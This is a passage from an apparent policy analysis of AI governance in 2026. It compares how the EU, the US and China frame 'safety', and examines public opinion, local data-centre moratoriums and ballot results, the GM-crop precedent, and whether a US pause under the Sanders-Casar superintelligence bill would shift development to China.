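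The third study, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looks for the differences in the wording of official texts from 2023 to 2025. The researchers moved a 15-word window through each set of documents and recorded which terms appeared together. They scored each pair with a measure that compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. If *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both, the score is

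ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

It is zero when the words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 when they appear only together.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| Guo and Zhang's reading | AI is a product to certify | AI is a system to make more reliable | AI is infrastructure that must not disturb social order |

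Guo and Zhang conclude that coordination fails because the three governments regulate different things under the same name, and not only because of rivalry or weak institutions.

The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 of the American windows. A word used once falls inside 15 overlapping windows of 15 words, so each probably occurs once in the American texts, close to "safety". The European result rests on far more text, with "health" in 975 windows, but "health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock phrase in EU legislation. The phrase supports the link with product law but is weak evidence about frontier models. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, so part of the apparent merging of the two ideas comes from the language.

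The American documents also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked early in 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do. For frontier developers, their strongest conclusion is mistaken. The EU and California regulate many of the same models, use the same kind of threshold, and require a safety plan and incident reports, so a company can reuse much of the work it does for one to comply with the other. The conclusion fits China better, because testing whether a chatbot respects socialist values does not help a company comply with EU law.

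### Do worried publics have stricter rules?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The survey did not include China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

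Countries with more worried publics don't necessarily have stricter AI rules. Americans are among the most worried about AI and the Chinese among the least, yet US rules tend to be looser than China's. South Korea had the least worried public in Pew's survey, but its national AI law, in effect since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Italians worry about three times as much as South Koreans, but live under the same AI Act as less worried Europeans.

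Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. General concern about AI does not show which risks people fear. Someone worried about losing a job or being fooled by a fake video may not care how a developer tests whether its model could help make biological weapons.

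Cause and effect may also run the other way, with people worrying less where they trust their government to control the technology. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, against a median of 55% across the 25 countries. The median was 53% for trust in the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The survey covers one point in time, so it doesn't show whether rules create trust or only reflect it.

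People are less divided over whether to regulate AI than over how much to worry about it. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of respondents said AI needed regulation. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Most Americans therefore supported federal rules well before Congress seriously considered them, which suggests that few voters had yet chosen a candidate based on the issue.

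That may be changing. Voter surveys in November 2026 suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had helped the Democrats win Congress, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. If electoral politics drives the rules, the new Congress should tighten them. Producers or veto points would be the more likely explanation if Congress doesn't.

### What civic epistemology can mean in China

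Jasanoff developed her theory for democracies, where people can openly challenge official knowledge and vote out a government they no longer believe. Chinese citizens can do neither, so the theory only partly applies to China. Her six dimensions still help to describe how officials want companies to prove a model safe. Companies present test questions and pass rates, regulators judge them, and the public sees a list of registered services but not the evidence behind it. This describes how the state establishes that a model is safe, but gives little idea of whether citizens find it convincing.

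Chinese people do sometimes influence the rules. In 2020 a magazine investigation into how delivery apps pushed their riders to dangerous speeds caused widespread anger, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 included protections for such workers. The regulator also invites comments on drafts. Its 2023 draft on generative AI would have required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After criticism from companies and legal scholars, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

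The Chinese state promoted AI to an enthusiastic public but held back genetically modified (GM) rice that its own experts had cleared. The agriculture ministry gave the insect-resistant rice safety certificates in 2009, but farmers did not get to grow it commercially, amid widespread public suspicion. Chinese officials evidently pay attention to whether people will accept a technology, even without elections. The concept of civic epistemology can therefore apply to China, but researchers would have to study it through complaints, scandals and comments on drafts, because opinion polls are less reliable where people may hide their views.

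### Whether Europe's revision counts against a cultural explanation

European habits of reasoning can't have changed much in the eight months between the proposal and the revised law, so they can't explain why the EU delayed its rules. The revision therefore counts against the idea that Europeans are simply more cautious. It is weaker evidence against Jasanoff's theory, which is about how governments justify decisions. EU legislators postponed the duties because the standards for proving compliance were unfinished, and they insisted that the level of protection would stay the same. American critics of state laws instead appeal to innovation and national competitiveness.

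Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review) that political commentators attributed the Commission's decision to pressure from the Trump administration. That pressure may have affected the timing, but it explains the content poorly. The largest American developers would have gained most from weaker duties on general-purpose models, but those duties survived. The main beneficiaries were companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European. The University of Turku also links the revision to the EU's reliance on small companies and start-ups, for which compliance costs are hardest to bear.

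The speed of the change is also hard to explain by veto points. The European Parliament and the member states could each have blocked the revision, yet the Parliament backed its version by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Even supporters of strict rules had reason to act, because otherwise the high-risk rules would have taken effect in August 2026 without finished standards. Doing nothing about GM crops, by contrast, kept the existing restrictions in place, which suited many governments.

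## American opposition to data centres in 2026

While Congress and the states argued over who should regulate AI models, American towns and counties began to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and support most other online services. The largest, known as hyperscale centres, have at least 5,000 servers, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York State. Data centres could use 6.7% to 12% of American electricity by 2028, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*.

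Americans had few occasions to object to GM crops, since farmers did not need a town's approval to plant them. A data centre needs land, water and a grid connection, and often a zoning decision from a local board. Its opponents could therefore turn up to fight a local decision, an opportunity that American critics of GM crops had lacked.

### Local moratoriums

States hold the power to regulate land use and pass part of it to cities, counties and townships. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys how local governments have used that power to pause data centre construction. Most of their moratoriums last 6 to 12 months, according to the survey's website (*Moratorium Nation*, 2026), and officials are supposed to use the time to study the effects and write permanent rules. DeKalb County in Georgia adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025, after a developer proposed a campus on about 95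 acres. The county's resolution listed concerns about diesel fumes from generators, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates.

By April 2026 Bommarito had found 222 moratoriums in 30 states. Most concerned data centres, but the total includes solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Of the 213 with a known date, 59 came from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026, more than six times the 2025 monthly rate. In June 2026 alone, local governments passed 173 data-centre moratoriums, up from 8 in June 2025, according to a chart of Bommarito's later data in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026).

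Other counts are lower. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (McGuireWoods, 2026) counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in August. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), which is based on records of local meetings, gave 632 jurisdictions in its headline but counted only 270 that adopted a moratorium between January and early September. If 173 of those came in June, fewer than 100 came in the other months, which is hard to reconcile with Bommarito's 130 by April. The trackers are evidently counting different things, so the exact size of the June peak is doubtful, though the rise itself is not.

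These moratoriums are precautionary in roughly the European Commission's sense, but many are badly drafted. Bommarito examined 348 texts and found that 59% did not define what they were stopping and 77% had no exemptions. Only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect, so some may not survive a legal challenge. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause helps only if governments use it to collect data and make companies more transparent.

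Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local governments to declare moratoriums on data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, concluded that it had no power to impose one, so it ended developers' automatic right to build instead. Each new data centre there now needs special approval.

### Blocked and delayed projects

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That value was more than three times the quarterly average for 2025, when the research firm's full-year total was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

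"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that over about two years opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion, so nearly three quarters of the total might still go ahead. These values come from developers' announcements, and developers have reason to announce large ones. McGuireWoods repeated the $64 billion figure in August 2026, when it was more than a year out of date.

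### New York, Texas and other states

New York's legislature passed a bill on data-centre development on 4 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that pauses environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year. Fifty megawatts is about as much power as 50,000 households use, by the rule of thumb in Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*. McGuireWoods calls the order the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres.

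In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centres pending an audit, which by late October was adding months to projects. A developer could own the land and hold every permit but still have no power. In November Texans elected a Democratic governor who has promised to keep a moratorium until the legislature passes comprehensive reforms, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026).

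Neither governor waited for a new law. Legislatures have moved more slowly, although McGuireWoods counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August. Maine's governor vetoed one, according to the Rockefeller Institute, but Maine voters passed three six-month local moratoriums in November. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set conditions instead of a pause. Developers there must pay for their own energy infrastructure and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits.

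### What voters decided

In April 2026, Port Washington, a Wisconsin town of about 12,000 people, held what appears to be the first American referendum on a data centre (Katzenberger, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*, 2026). By 13 November, voters across the country had decided 47 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 46 of them (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Six of those votes took place before the national elections of 3 November. The other 41 took place on election day, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists them by type.

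| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| A ban on most data centres, or only on large ones | 12 | Passed |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| A non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| A non-binding statement in favour of them | 7 | Failed |
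| Rezoning land, or approving a use or a project's terms | 6 | Failed |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Failed |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Nine of the measures had no legal force. The only result in the industry's favour came from Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure requiring extra review. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that the council had already made room for.

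On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two public bond measures for a $6.6 billion data centre already under construction, according to Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The measures bring the year's tally to 46 of 49. Defeating them would not by itself have stopped construction. Hollis, Maine, had a vote scheduled for 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, had one for 15 December.

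Ballot results make Americans look more united against data centres than they are. Somebody has to put a question on the ballot, and residents who are content with a data centre seldom collect signatures. Majority voting also makes results more uniform than opinion. Curi counted 43 restrictive outcomes to one on election day, but reports that an average of 75% of voters favoured restriction. If support is at about that level in most towns, almost every town will vote for restriction.

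Polls, which avoid this selection problem, give similar figures. In a March Gallup poll, seven in ten people opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). A June Fox News poll found 67% against local AI data centres, as Toldi reported in *Extra* (2026). An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

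The 48% matters most to politicians, who can safely ignore mild disapproval. But the Gallup and Fox questions were about people's own neighbourhoods, and someone can oppose a data centre nearby while being happy to use one in another state.

### What went ahead

Construction hardly slowed before the election. On 31 October, Davis and Olson reported that the industry was still building at a "blistering pace", although there were more than 300 local moratoriums. Their map shows 181 data centres under construction and 539 more planned. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and construction on nearly half of that was already well advanced. Developers had signed leases worth $1 trillion.

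New York's pause had delayed nearly one gigawatt, about 2% of the capacity the industry expected to add in 2027. The larger delays had several causes. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, ran into local opposition, permit problems and a shortage of power, and Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of the delay. Opposition caused some of that delay, but nobody can say how much.

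Moratoriums also take effect slowly. Officials usually let projects with permits continue, and a large campus takes years to build, so the capacity arriving in 2027 mostly reflects decisions companies made before the backlash. Any effect should appear later. Curi reports that analysts consider about 60% of the capacity planned for 2028 to be at risk of delay, but that is a loose standard, and the same analysts expected building to slow rather than stop.

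Developers often consider several sites for one project, so a project blocked in one place may be built in another. Totals of blocked projects don't show how often this happens, and finding out would require tracking each project to its next site. National capacity has continued to grow, but this is equally consistent with developers moving to friendlier counties and with a long queue of other projects that nobody opposed.

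Half of new AI data centres are going to places with too few reporters to examine the costs and benefits, according to Baker's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren't* (2026). This may be displacement, with companies choosing places where they will face less scrutiny. But companies also want cheap land and spare power, and rural counties that have them tend to have few journalists. Baker's organisation, Rebuild Local News, campaigns for support for local journalism, so it has an interest in the explanation that companies are avoiding scrutiny.

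### Electricity bills or fear of AI

Most opponents talk about a data centre's effects on the area rather than the computing done inside it. The early Data Center Watch report found that opposition was "largely motivated by local concerns", commonly higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. After the November votes, Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, pointed to electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over bills and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organisers had fought over these issues for years. One resident quoted in Fortune said the cost of improving a utility's network for a data centre "goes to the people".

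Bommarito's survey is better evidence than such statements. County boards in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado stopped data centres, solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage in various combinations, sometimes in a single document. Fears that AI will take jobs or escape human control can't explain the opposition to solar farms. These projects are all large, arrive quickly and catch local governments without rules for them. A measure that passed in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, whether or not it involves AI. This is product-based regulation in a pure form, since it would treat a steelworks the same way.

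Opponents' stated reasons may still understate their fear of AI, because only some arguments carry legal weight. Courts expect a moratorium to rest on findings about public health, safety or welfare. A resident who believes that AI will ruin the country gains nothing by saying so at a zoning hearing, and is better off talking about noise. American critics of GM crops were in a similar position after 1986. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists fears about jobs among the causes of the revolt, alongside bills and water. The general concern about AI that Pew found among Americans could also make people more willing to attend a meeting about a data centre they would dislike anyway.

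A pollster could separate the two motives by describing the same building to one group as a centre for AI and to another as a centre for storing photographs and bank records. If both groups opposed it equally, fear of AI would be adding little to the opposition.

It matters whether opponents object to the local effects of data centres or to AI itself, because companies can pay to address local effects. Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities with data centres, and Meta has announced a fund of the same size for teachers, police and fire departments. OpenAI has promised tens of millions of dollars for school lunches, parks and other causes. Several developers have also promised to cover their own power and infrastructure costs. Voters have some reason to doubt this last promise, since a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren in October found that the major companies were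 not yet paying those costs in full. If they did, much of the opposition over bills might fade, but community funding would do little to reassure people who oppose AI itself.

### The European precedent

The GM controversy was an obvious precedent both for people who wanted to slow AI and for those who wanted to stop them. Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019) examines the controversy and describes genetic engineering in terms that could easily apply to AI. In his description, it is a long-awaited technology, developed mainly by American companies, that promises longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and officials consider it safe, while some commentators warn of a planet-wide catastrophe.

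Part of that parallel has weakened since 2019. Most scientists in the field disagreed with European campaigners against GM food, but some AI scientists are among the critics of AI. By October 2026 a small group of leading researchers was openly challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies, during what *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) calls a safety crisis.

Five conditions helped the European campaigners. Alarming events had made the public wary, sympathetic politicians held office, and a minority of governments could block approvals for everyone. Newspapers covered the technology heavily, often with hostility, and shoppers gained nothing from it. In 2023, when small groups first demonstrated for a pause on the most powerful AI models, few of these conditions seemed to hold. No shock had turned people against AI, no party in power wanted a pause, and many people were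 finding chatbots useful.

No crisis comparable to mad cow disease set off the opposition to data centres in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, after local moratoriums had peaked in June, and the industry's crisis came in October. Both may have influenced the November vote, but the six earlier ballots had already gone the same way. Battery storage did have such a trigger, as moratoriums on it multiplied after a major fire at the Moss Landing site in California in January 2025. The nearest European parallel for data centres is the autumn of 1996, when the first cargoes of GM soybeans reached port. Americans likewise reacted to the arrival of the technology itself, as developers proposed data centre campuses in counties that had never thought about them.

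Political support for data centres has changed more than anything else since 2023. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a central theme of his campaign and won a Senate seat for the Democrats. Shapiro, who had boasted in 2025 of a $20 billion Amazon investment in Pennsylvania, was attacking "predatory developers" by August 2026, and his Republican opponent wanted to halt construction. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, an ally of Donald Trump, ran advertisements attacking his rival for welcoming data centres. Toldi reports 1,500 planned sites in 232 of the 435 congressional districts, so the issue reaches most of the country.

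European campaigners had allies mainly on one side of politics, including the Greens, while American opponents of data centres have found them in both parties. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures in November, but data centres can explain only part of that, since the party had many other issues to campaign on. The support has limits. Unions are among the strongest backers of construction, and Virginia, the country's biggest data-centre hub, has a Democratic government. More importantly, these politicians oppose the buildings or the terms on which companies put them up, and few have asked a developer to stop training a model.

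The American system has far more vetoes than the European one did, but each covers a smaller area. In 1999 five governments could hold up a crop for the whole EU, whereas an Ohio township can stop a data centre only in that township. A developer needs only one willing community, so opponents can stop a project only if every suitable community refuses. If ten communities have suitable sites and each independently has a 75% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6%.

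That calculation is too favourable to developers in two ways. Communities copy each other, so refusals are not independent. Georgia had 24 local moratoriums on data centres in April, by Bommarito's count, and almost 40 by August, according to Georgia Tech researchers cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). And a state can close every site within its borders at once. In 2026 even Texas was holding up grid connections, though in 2023 it was reasonable to expect that a company facing strict rules in California would move there. Hundreds of separate local rules are also expensive to deal with. E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* describes local politics as harder for the big technology companies than the statehouses, where they need to lobby only one government at a time.

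Europe's GM law stayed in force when nobody acted, but an American moratorium on data centres expires, and developers can then apply again unless the county has adopted stricter rules. By April, 50 of the 222 moratoriums Bommarito counted had expired or been replaced by other rules. The ballot measures passed in November may last longer, since 17 of them were full or partial bans, which don't expire on their own.

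Hostile coverage is the condition with the least evidence for or against it. National news organisations covered the revolt heavily, but according to Baker, half of the projects went to places with hardly any reporters, so residents there must have organised largely through other means. Seattle's councillors received more than 98,000 emails before the city council froze large new data centres in June. Heavy coverage may have helped to turn Europeans against GM food, but much of the American coverage came after the local campaigns had begun, so it can't have started them.

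AI's usefulness may have protected chatbots from the fate of GM food, but it has not protected data centres, because a town that refuses one gives up none of the benefits of AI. Residents of an Ohio town with a ban can still use ChatGPT, which runs on computers elsewhere. European shoppers gave up just as little when supermarkets dropped GM soya. A town that refuses does lose tax revenue, construction jobs and whatever the developer offers, so companies try to give towns more to lose by offering payments. In Louisiana, teachers received bonuses of $50,000 after Meta built a data centre there.

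## A pause in one country and whether development would move

A county can block a data centre, but the company can still train its model elsewhere. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would halt US work on the most advanced AI, but companies in other countries could continue.

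### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on some other systems. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but requires developers above it to test and report rather than stop.

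The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

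Nobody can say how long such a pause would last. Europe's halt on GM crops was also meant to last only until new rules were ready, and it lasted almost five years. A president could shorten the AI pause by filling posts quickly or prolong it by leaving them empty.

The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people and to help design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as automating research and hacking into computers. Reason is a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, but its reading is hard to fault. If it is right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell, and American firms that run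 downloaded Chinese models could also be breaking the law.

Some supporters of regulation think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, have endorsed the bill.

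Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but President Trump could still veto the bill. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

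### The argument that China would take the lead

The main objection is that American restraint would give China the lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

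Sanders replies that the two countries can agree to stop together, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on nuclear missiles. That supports a treaty but doesn't settle what the United States should do before there is one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more complete answer in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The group would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were still determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

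Another reply is that being first is worth little to a country that can't control what it builds. The two sides differ on this point, and a simple calculation shows why. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagined an 80% chance that things go well if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Suppose a pause would raise the careful company's chance to 90%, but with probability *q* a rival would get there first. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q*, which is above 80% only if *q* is below one third.

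These numbers are invented to show what the argument depends on. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, so a long pause would gain little. Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Neither can settle the matter without some idea of *q*, which depends on how easily development could move.

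### How development could move

It could move by four routes: companies could relocate, foreign rivals could catch up, companies could build their computing abroad, or researchers could leave.

BASF moved its plant-science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina when it gave up on selling GM crops in Europe. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, similarly moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had complicated its fund-raising. But Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had little to move. A frontier developer would have to move its computers and staff and bring its investors along, and the Sanders bill would make it a crime to fund a forbidden system as well as to build one. Moving would be easiest for companies that already have large laboratories abroad, such as Google, whose DeepMind division has its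 headquarters in London.

Chinese companies are the only rivals close behind the American ones. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the industry, put the lead at nine months in late November, up from three to six months (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A pause in the United States would not remove the copies already in use around the world.

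China is much further behind in computing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. They estimated the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Huawei's.

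The Huawei site is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was 27 months ago, in August 2024, when the record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI, where Cottier and Bye work.

China has the buildings and the electricity but lacks chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of its data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. But American export controls limit what Nvidia may sell there and which machines Chinese factories may buy, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth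 of Nvidia's total computing power.

The gap may widen because AI chips need a fast kind of memory that Chinese factories struggle to make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's computing output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China can supply, it would reach only about 11%.

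These forecasts depend on the controls staying in place. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers are also learning to manage without American chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

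American companies could train their models in other countries, such as the Gulf states, where several are already building data centers. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in early 2025 and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems. That left about 10% for everyone else, far too little to replace the American machines quickly.

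But a company could get round the pause without replacing them all. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second reach the bill's threshold in about 12 days, and a modest data centre can hold that many. Moving the largest training runs would be much harder, and the chips would still have to come from Nvidia or another company subject to American controls. Huawei is not an alternative for now, because it has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad while it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

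**Researchers leaving.** Many of the people who build American AI came from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than Americans did. Some of them might go home if their work became illegal. In the closest precedent, American stem-cell scientists mostly responded to Bush's funding limits by finding other money or foreign partners rather than leaving. But they could legally continue their work with private funds, which AI researchers could not do under a full pause. This is probably the fastest of the four routes, because a person can move in weeks, but researchers would be of limited use in a country without enough chips.

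### What European rules moved

Europe regulated AI first, so it is the obvious place to look for displacement. Its rules have delayed products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, and Apple launched its AI features there months late. The companies mostly blamed European privacy and competition laws, or uncertainty about how officials would apply them, rather than the AI Act.

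There is much less evidence that Europe's rules moved development elsewhere. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, stayed in Paris. By Stanford University's count, European institutions released only three notable models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. But Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. American companies also had far more capital and computing power.

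The AI Act also gives developers little reason to leave. It applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, so a company can't avoid it by training in Texas instead of Paris. The EU's GM rules, by contrast, restrict planting at home but allow imports. The Sanders bill restricts both development and deployment. Whether foreign models could still reach Americans would depend largely on how strictly officials enforced the rules on possession and use, so the European experience with AI is a poor guide to what a pause would do.

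### How much time a pause would gain

In a simple model, the effect of a pause depends on the size of the lead and the speed of the rival. The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast.

Suppose the leader stops for *T* months while a rival, *L* months behind, advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's former speed. If we measure progress in months of the leader's normal work and put the leader at 0 when it stops, the rival starts at −*L* and reaches *rt* − *L* after *t* months. It catches up after *L*/*r* months if the pause lasts that long.

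If the pause ends by then, the most advanced AI in the world is no further along than when the pause began, so the pause has delayed the frontier by the full *T* months. If the pause lasts longer, the rival has moved the frontier to *rT* − *L*. Without the pause the frontier would have been at *T*, so the delay is *T* − (*rT* − *L*), or *T*(1 − *r*) + *L*.

For a pause of two years and a rival six months behind, the results are as follows.

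| Rival's speed (*r*) | Rival draws level after | Delay to the frontier when the pause ends | Rival's lead when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 24 months | 24 months | None |

The last two columns add up to 24 in every row because each month of the pause either delays the frontier or gives the rival a month's lead, and *r* determines the split. People who expect a pause to work and people who expect it to give China the lead may agree on everything except *r*.

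The rival's present speed is a poor guide to *r* because it depends partly on help from the leaders. Chinese companies have roughly kept pace with American ones, but that doesn't show that *r* is close to 1. Parekh lists three kinds of help they have had: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Parekh reports that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three in November. Rivals also benefit from published research and from knowing that a method works.

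A leader that has paused produces nothing new for its rivals to copy. They could still distil the models it had already released, which would help them catch up, but they would have to make any further advances themselves. If a rival advanced at full speed for the first six months of a two-year pause, until it caught up, and at half speed for the remaining 18, it would finish nine months ahead of the leader, and the pause would have delayed the frontier by 15 months.

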